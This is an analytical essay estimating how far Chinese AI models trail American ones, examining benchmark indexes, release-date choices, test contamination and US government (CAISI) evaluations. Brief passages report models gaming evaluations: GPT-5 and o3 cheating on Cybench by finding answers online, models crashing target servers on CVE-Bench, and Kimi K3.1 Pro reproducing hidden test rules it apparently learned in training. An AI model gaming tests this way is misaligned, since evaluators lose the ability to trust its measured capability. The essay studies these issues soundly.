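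| Forward-looking, Moonshot's own trend | – | 8.6 months |
| Forward-looking, Z.ai's trend | – | 8.8 months |
| Forward-looking, Chinese trend | – | 11 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The trend lines give a longer lag because K3 was well above the line through earlier Chinese models. Later releases are needed to tell whether K3 was an outlier or the start of a faster trend.

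The estimate of 1.5 months looks precise only because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out 12 days apart. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) described K3's score as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. Raschka counts K3's lag on the same company's Progress Index from that date, which gives 84 days at launch and 95 when the weights came out. When several American models have nearly the same score, a difference of a fraction of a point can double the measured lag.

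Most of the jump from 1.5 months to 5.3 comes from changing the tests. scaling01 first used K3's Artificial Analysis score to estimate its score on Epoch's index, assuming the usual relationship between the two, and got 158.3. That is about level with GPT-5.5 and would mean a lag of just under three months. Early results on Epoch's own benchmarks, including a weak one on FrontierMath, then lowered the estimate to 155.5, which added about two and a half months to the lag. This fits the Artificial Analysis index's heavy weighting of agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well.

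Even the longer figure is uncertain. scaling01 gives K3's score on Epoch's index a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's data from May, the bottom of that interval is about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top with GPT-5.5. K3's backward-looking lag could therefore plausibly have been anywhere from three to seven months.

The forward-looking figures use a different American model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was much stronger than K3, so it did not affect the backward-looking lag, but Chinese labs still had to match it. scaling01 put its score at about 161 and projected that Moonshot, improving by 13.8 points a year, would reach that score on 23 December 2026. That is 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and 5.3 months after K3's launch in July. The shorter figure is the estimate of how long Moonshot still needed as of July.

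Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. scaling01 rates Claude Fable 5 about as highly as Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index. This is only a loose check, since Chinese models tend to look better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch's index.

A forecast in the other direction did worse. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend in the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the gap would reach zero on the date in its title. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Dborin had also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it flat at just under five months.

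These differences matter for the claim, common after K3, that within months the American lead had shrunk from six or eight months to a few weeks. The longer figure resembles CAISI's measurement of DeepSeek in April, and the shorter one resembles K3's position on the Artificial Analysis index in July, so the two figures differ in both the measure and the model. On Epoch's index, open-weight models were six months behind in early 2026 under the stricter rule, and K3 was about five months behind in July. That narrowing of about a month is well within the margin of error. It gives little support to the idea that the lead is collapsing, or to the expectation of some defenders of the controls that it will widen.

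### Release dates and unreleased models

Every lag so far uses the dates companies announced or released their models, which may be long after they finished training them. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index, came out 136 days (about 4.5 months) after Fable 5, 199 days (about 6.5 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and 241 days (about 8 months) after Anthropic's staff first had access to a version of it. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are about equally capable, Moonshot's lag in reaching that level could be any of these three, depending on which date is used.

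OpenAI's o3 is a less extreme case than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's data show that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Epoch found that no Chinese model had passed o3 by mid-December 2025, eight months after its release and almost a year after its announcement, though the version OpenAI showed in December 2024 may not have been the one it later released.

Chinese labs also finish their models before they release them. The lag between finishing dates therefore equals the lag between release dates, plus the American lab's delay before release, minus the Chinese lab's. If an American lab waits three months and a Chinese lab waits two weeks, a three-month lag between releases means a lag of five and a half months between finishing dates. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and scaling01 warns that the version Anthropic's staff had in February may not have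 been the Mythos Preview that Anthropic later tested and described.

A much stronger unreleased American model lengthens the forward-looking lag but does not change the backward-looking one. In the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, the opening post put the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply argued that the true gap was about six months, since Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. But K2.6 had not matched Mythos, so this affects only the forward-looking lag. To show that the backward-looking lag was longer than the opening post claimed, one would need to know when an American lab first had a model as good as K2.6.

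The right date to measure the gap from depends on what the controls are supposed to achieve. For a company choosing a model to buy, only public releases matter. If the aim is to give American defenders a head start, the gap should be measured from when they got Mythos Preview, two months before the public release of Fable 5. If AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects, the most important date is when Anthropic's own researchers could first use the model. Public leaderboards leave out the lead gained from using a model before its release, which is one reason people who accept the follower reading give them little weight.

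### Few models, many skills

Only a handful of models ever set a record for their country, so one release can change a trend line substantially. scaling01's trend line for Anthropic rises by 25 points a year on Epoch's index with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it. Any forecast of whether Chinese labs will catch up with Anthropic therefore depends heavily on this one model, for which Epoch had not published a score.

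An index also has to treat capability as a single quantity. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't really one, but made the assumption for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well for most benchmarks in their data, but Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The developers seem to have concentrated on different skills.

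K3's lag also varies by skill. On FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, so its lag in difficult mathematics was more than seven months. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that only Fable 5 scored higher, which makes the lag 37 days at most. In Arena's ranking for building web pages, K3 was ahead of every American model, so it had no lag. An overall figure of five months depends on how much weight each skill gets. Epoch sets the weights statistically, giving more to benchmarks that distinguish well between models. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, including hacking, which is sensible for a government worried about security but would be odd for a company that wants to build websites.

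## Leaked questions and training to the test

Every estimate of the gap, in points or in months, assumes that equal scores mean equal ability. Inflated scores distort the comparison between countries only if one country's scores are inflated more than the other's. Suppose a Chinese model scores three points below an American one, but leaked questions added ten points to the Chinese score and six to the American one. The real gap would be seven points. If leaks had added ten points to both scores, the real gap would still be three.

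### Four ways to raise a score

The most blatant way to inflate a benchmark score is to train on the test's questions and answers, either on purpose or because software that collects web pages for training picked up the benchmark files. Training on paraphrases or translations of the questions has a similar effect. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the indirect routes. Direct and indirect routes both count as contamination.

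Developers can also write new practice tasks that resemble a known test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for training on the test's own examples. According to Cloutier and colleagues, developers can easily raise their public scores with practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark. This is ordinary optimisation rather than contamination, and it may make the model better at that kind of task, but the score then overstates how good the model is at other work. The boundary between optimisation and contamination is blurry, since a practice problem that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers is a paraphrase of it.

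The fourth way is to choose which results or versions of a model to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had a rating with a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high, which is half of the American lead on Arena in March 2026. New votes after the release would correct this error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a variant that won because voters liked its style.

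Moonshot's choice of benchmarks for Kimi K3 was a milder form of selection, and American companies are selective too. Marie pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (September 2026) that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6, if judged only by published results. Companies often publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools they used.

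Leaked questions can raise a score a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small Alibaba model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three full repetitions of six benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points more than the first. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, leakage raised the score from 22% to 40%. But a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 60%, so good training data raised the score more than leaked questions did.

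### How testers look for leakage

One way to check for leaked questions is to write a new version of an old test and see whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had been public for years. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, and some models' accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. The leading models of the time lost very little.

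*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) kept the structure of GSM8K problems and changed the names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but wasn't. The second result is poor evidence of leakage, because an irrelevant sentence can also mislead a model that has never seen the problem.

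A model may score lower on a rewritten test because the new version is harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of common sense, lowered the scores of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. They therefore subtracted an uncontaminated model's drop from the drop of each model they examined. To check this method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the original test produced a corrected drop of 18.7 points, while training on legitimate practice questions produced none.

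The method failed to detect models that had trained on the paraphrases, because these models did well on the paraphrased test too. Xiao and Cheng detected them by using newly written questions, on which the models scored 33 points lower than on the paraphrases.

Another check is to use tests newer than a model's training data. In 2023 the programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Balunović and colleagues (2025) created *MathArena*, which tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. They found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, after using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict newly published text rather than how well they answer exam questions.

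The most direct evidence of leaked questions is that a model can recall them. A tester can show the model the first part of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Qin and colleagues used a stricter version on base models, which have been through the main training run but not post-training. They asked a benchmark question and let the model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, with the correct answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

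Even exact matches can mislead. All four models in that study reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily produce the other. Finding no match doesn't rule out contamination either, since Xiao and Cheng note that reinforcement learning after the main training run can conceal it.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacements

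SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. But the original fixes are public, as are many discussions of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports signs of leakage in the company's own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that the project, Django, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

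OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Claude quoted a code comment verbatim, and Gemini produced one fix when given only the problem's identification number.

A model may get some details right without having seen the question in training. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models named the right file without looking it up as much as 76% of the time on SWE-bench, and up to 53% of the time on material outside the benchmark. A bug report often contains enough clues to guess the file, but an exact comment or line number is much harder to guess.

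The tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for using a different function name from the original. A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on such problems that has little to do with programming skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic kept using SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.7 but excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from the headline score. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

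*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indexes. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's designers wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects. This keeps the answers out of data collected from those projects, but it doesn't stop AI developers from training models on similar tasks.

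In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two Chinese models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may come from the altered tasks being harder rather than from training to the test. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their ability carried over.

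### Is the inflation larger for Chinese models?

Few studies test Chinese and American models in the same way, and the older ones contain several bad results for Chinese models. A model from the Yi series, made by the Chinese company 01.AI, had the largest drop on GSM1k, though Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models also showed signs of overfitting. In *MathArena*, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was the most extreme outlier on AIME 2024.

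*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether models could complete problems from MATH-500, a public mathematics test, after seeing the first 60% of each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word about 55% of the time, compared with about 4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, its rate fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the Chinese model had seen much more of this test than the American model had. Qwen2.5-Math specialises in mathematics and Llama doesn't, so some of the difference may reflect how much mathematical text each developer collected.

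A larger comparison by Xiao and Cheng found that leakage had raised scores without favouring some models much more than others. It covered 47 public models, including Qwen, Yi and InternLM from China and Llama, Gemma and Phi from the United States. Xiao and Cheng ranked the models on the original questions from four tests and again on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The largest effect was 16 points, for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, but only three of the 188 combinations of model and test showed unusual contamination on both of the study's checks.

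This result is reassuring about whole leaderboards but less so about the top ranks. The 47 models differed widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easy to get. A move of three places would be enough to swap the best Chinese and American models. Lags in months also depend on the size of score differences, which can change even when ranks don't. The models also predate reasoning models and agents, so the result may not hold for Kimi K3 or its rivals.

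In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, comparing DeepSeek V4 Flash with the American models GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified bug report piece by piece, without showing the code. Each model, on more than 65% of the problems, produced specific details it had not yet been shown, and on more than 18% it reproduced parts of the actual fix or tests.

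The researchers then disguised the code by renaming files and functions, changing their order and rewriting passages without altering what the program did. The four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguises did not lower success rates on problems newer than the models, so the disguises had not simply made the work harder. This is the best evidence that leakage raises American scores on this test too. But none of the four was its developer's strongest model by the time of the study.

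Other studies cover only one country. OpenAI's investigation of SWE-bench Verified included no Chinese models. Qin and colleagues tested four Chinese base models and no American ones on 20 benchmarks. They recalculated each model's average after marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Developer | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
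| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because it penalizes models for leaked questions they might have solved without having seen them. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 100% to 3.7%, which surely understates its ability to program. DeepSeek's and Tencent's averages changed little. Chinese developers vary so much that an average for "Chinese models" would describe few of them.

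Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because those companies don't release their base models. Researchers are therefore more likely to find leakage in Chinese models even if it is equally common in American ones.

The most worrying recent case involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades each task with hidden tests. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that in 23% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro had stated rules found only in those tests, as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule, which a good guess wouldn't explain.

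Qin and colleagues found the same pattern at a lower rate. K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks while it was solving them, and K3's did on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it probably learned the rules during that added training. In August, Cloutier and colleagues were still using version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, so K3 may have been built too early to be trained on version 4.0. Its low rates may show how often a model produces such rules by chance, but they don't show that K3 wasn't trained on older tests.

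Moonshot's reported scores put K3.1 Pro 7.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If K3.1 Pro passed all nine of those tasks only because it recalled the hidden rules, the recall added about 14 points, and GPT-6 Astra would lead without it. If K3.1 Pro would have passed them anyway, the recall added nothing. Qin and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra for the same problem, so even an exact correction to K3.1 Pro's score would not give a fair comparison.

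Writing in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says he thinks Chinese open-weight labs focus "slightly more" on benchmark scores than comparable American labs do, because the Chinese labs need a reputation for keeping up with the frontier to raise money and win users. Lambert also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. Similarly, SemiAnalysis staff prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although K3 may score higher on the firm's own tests. They partly credit Anthropic's better products, such as its coding tool, so their preference is only weak evidence of inflated scores.

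Lambert's "slightly more" seems about right. Some Chinese models have much more inflated scores than typical American ones, but broader comparisons don't show a large difference between the two countries. For the leading models of late 2026, nobody has published a comparison good enough to determine how many points to subtract from the Chinese scores. A Chinese model that ties an American one on an old public test is probably somewhat behind.

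### Leakage and the effect of the controls

Correcting for leaked questions changes the estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind US ones, but not the estimate of how far behind they would have been without export controls. If the correction raises the measured lag from three months to five, it weakens the claim of parity but doesn't show that the controls caused any of the lag.

How much a developer's scores are inflated seems to depend more on its habits and incentives than on its supply of chips. Baidu and Tencent face the same export rules, but in Qin and colleagues' recalculation Baidu's base model lost 16.6 points and Tencent's model lost 1.3. Meta has plenty of chips and still tested 27 variants on Arena. Chip shortages may still contribute to the inflation, as a defender of the controls might argue, because practising for a test takes less compute than building a generally better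 model, so a lab with few chips has more reason to do it.

Leakage can also distort the trend. If Chinese developers have recently started to train more heavily on public tests, the gap on those tests would shrink even if the gap in ability stayed the same. Some of the apparent catching-up since 2025 may have happened this way, and that part is not evidence that the controls failed. Discounting it makes the catching-up smaller, but does not show that the controls slowed anyone down.

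## US government tests of Chinese models

Held-out tests reduce the risk of leaked questions. The US government runs some through CAISI, which has published general assessments of Chinese models since September 2025. The eight-month lag that many people cited before Kimi K3 appeared comes from these tests. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The department also writes the chip export rules. Late in 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its published tests carry the older name.

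### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

For its first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

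In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. The first three benchmarks are agentic, and the rest consist of questions with short answers.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
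| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

CAISI judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That understates some of the gains, since K2 Thinking scored about 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and seven points higher on each mathematics contest. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025. However, it scored lower than both Opus 4 and GPT-5, which was three months older, on all three agentic tests.

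### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's most detailed comparison came on 1 May 2026, about a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. It covered nine benchmarks in five fields, including two held-out tests.

One held-out test was the "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside organisations may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built itself. In PortBench, the model rewrites a working command-line program, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes.

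The suite also included CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI compiled from 285 difficult "capture the flag" hacking puzzles. OpenAI's FrontierScience has olympiad problems and research-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
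| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All fields | CAISI rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

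DeepSeek was within six points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science, but 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 behind on PortBench. The ceiling effect explains part of that difference.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more revealing, because a test's ceiling can shrink a lead but can't reverse it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, though some of those margins are small enough to be due to chance. It trailed by 14, 16 and 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but led by an average of just under one point across the other six tests. DeepSeek was therefore level with Opus 4.6 on most of CAISI's tests, and its lower overall rating comes from the three where it trailed by 14 points or more.

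The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 on PortBench is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI later reported standard errors of 5.4 points for DeepSeek's score and 2.6 for GPT-5.5's, so the standard error of the difference is about six points, and the gap is almost six times as large.

### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's technical report rates V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. By CAISI's ratings, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

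CAISI and DeepSeek mostly disagree about which tests to use. CAISI says that DeepSeek did worse on some reasoning and agentic tests that were not in its report, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI has not released that test.

CAISI's chart of this disagreement makes it look larger than it is. One half shows the tests that DeepSeek selected, and the other shows only tests from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lagged, omitting the mathematics contests where it did well. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because CAISI calculated it from the whole suite using item response theory.

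### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped a test because DeepSeek did well on it. But that doesn't make the choice of fields neutral. CAISI gave hacking and abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight each, and DeepSeek did badly in both.

CAISI also ran every model in the same simple harness, with a limit of a million "weighted" tokens for each PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond task and half a million for each SWE-Bench Verified task. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so counting all tokens equally would mostly measure rereading. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, then adds 23% of the distinct tokens it reads and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million distinct ones, or 20 million counting repeats,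 has a weighted total of 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000, which is just under the million-token limit.

Equal limits keep a tester from giving a favoured model more attempts, but results at a single limit can't show whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-5.5 would improve more with a higher limit.

CAISI ran DeepSeek on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test without tools, so the check would not reveal a fault in how the harness handled DeepSeek's commands on PortBench.

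CAISI ran DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers, which also kept its questions away from DeepSeek. It reached the American models through cloud services in its next assessment, and presumably in this one, so the PortBench tasks passed through computers that CAISI didn't control. An American company could in principle have learned something about those tasks from earlier tests. There is no evidence that any did, but PortBench is more securely hidden from Chinese developers than from American ones.

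### GLM-5.2 and later assessments

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment of the model on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3's launch. CAISI again used nine benchmarks but replaced ARC-AGI-2 with ExploitBench, a public hacking test. This change meant the assessment no longer covered abstract reasoning, and it left PortBench as the only held-out test of capability. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

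According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI's held-out test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. A second Chinese company had therefore claimed a much smaller gap than CAISI found.

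CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the scores give little reason to think that Chinese models were catching up. Both models took the same seven tests outside hacking and scored within about two points of each other on every one. GLM-5.2 came out almost two months later, so its lag on those tests should have been longer. It did better on the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond, with 39% against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek, which may help explain the shorter overall lag, as may the new mix of tests. The estimates must be uncertain by at least a couple of months, since models with such similar scores got lags of six and eight months.

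The assessment also shows that small choices in testing can affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a larger gap than most of those between models in mathematics. Using the prompt counts in CAISI's favour, since a tester who wanted a low score could have left it out.

CAISI has not published a general assessment of a Chinese model since then, judging by NIST's list of publications in early December. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart in July, but only on hacking. Its September assessment of GLM-5.3 also covered only hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The eight-month figure describes a DeepSeek model from April, and CAISI has published no equivalent for K3 or K3.1 Pro,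 which are stronger.

### Doubts about the tester

Nobody outside CAISI can check a PortBench score. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the test, but its July assessment still gave only a brief one. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* thinks DeepSeek tuned its model for public benchmarks and that the model is less generally intelligent than GPT-5.5. The commenter also gives a less charitable interpretation of the results, which is that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter adds that a biased tester could skew the results just by overlooking more of the faults that hurt the other side's models.

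The lag doesn't depend on PortBench alone, though. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation, and DeepSeek's gap there was almost the same size. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and the gap there was larger. Other researchers can download DeepSeek's weights and try to reproduce that result. *How far behind are open models?* also found longer lags on private benchmarks than on public ones. These results don't rule out faults in CAISI's harness, but they make it unlikely that CAISI simply wrote a test that suits American models.

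CAISI also works for a government that wants American AI to win. When it published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include evaluating the systems of "adversaries" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Commerce officials could cite a large gap as proof that their export controls work.

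They could also use a small gap to argue for stricter controls, so it isn't obvious which result they would prefer. CAISI has also published findings that don't fit Lutnick's message. It reported that K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 in a mathematics contest and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American rival on most tests. It found that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent.

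CAISI has also looked for faults that help American models. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched its records for cases where a model had cheated, for example by finding the answer online. On Cybench, CAISI identified three such cases by GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3, and none by the DeepSeek or Alibaba models it checked. Successes that depended on cheating were rare on Cybench, appearing in at least 0.3% of records. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench the figure was at least 4.8%, because some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These rates are for all the models together, so the rate for any one model could be higher.

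#### The cost comparison

Critics have a stronger case against CAISI's early claim about price. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", based on a single American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. The comparison shows that buyers had one good American alternative, but not that comparable U.S. models were cheaper in general.

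In 2026 CAISI again used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, but explained why. It had excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

The price comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, and it left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, so it gives little idea of what a buyer would pay for difficult work. These limits don't affect the eight-month estimate, which doesn't use prices. Prices also aren't good evidence about China's chip supply, since a company can sell tokens below cost to win customers.

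#### Whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. It also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. But in its text, CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, and did not say that the gap is widening.

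The gap may appear to be widening in large part because of one company, OpenAI. Its GPT-5.5 came out only about a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI rated it 261 points above Opus 4.6, a larger difference than the 199 points between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek. If CAISI had drawn its chart a week earlier, without GPT-5.5, the American lead would have looked much smaller. The six-month lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2 in July doesn't support a widening gap either.

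The two measures could also both be right. The Artificial Analysis index contains different tests, and Chinese models may keep pace on those while falling further behind on abstract puzzles or long programming jobs. CAISI has too few results from its held-out tests to establish a trend. It has published PortBench scores for only two Chinese models, and the scores were nearly the same.

### Weaknesses that a small American model shares

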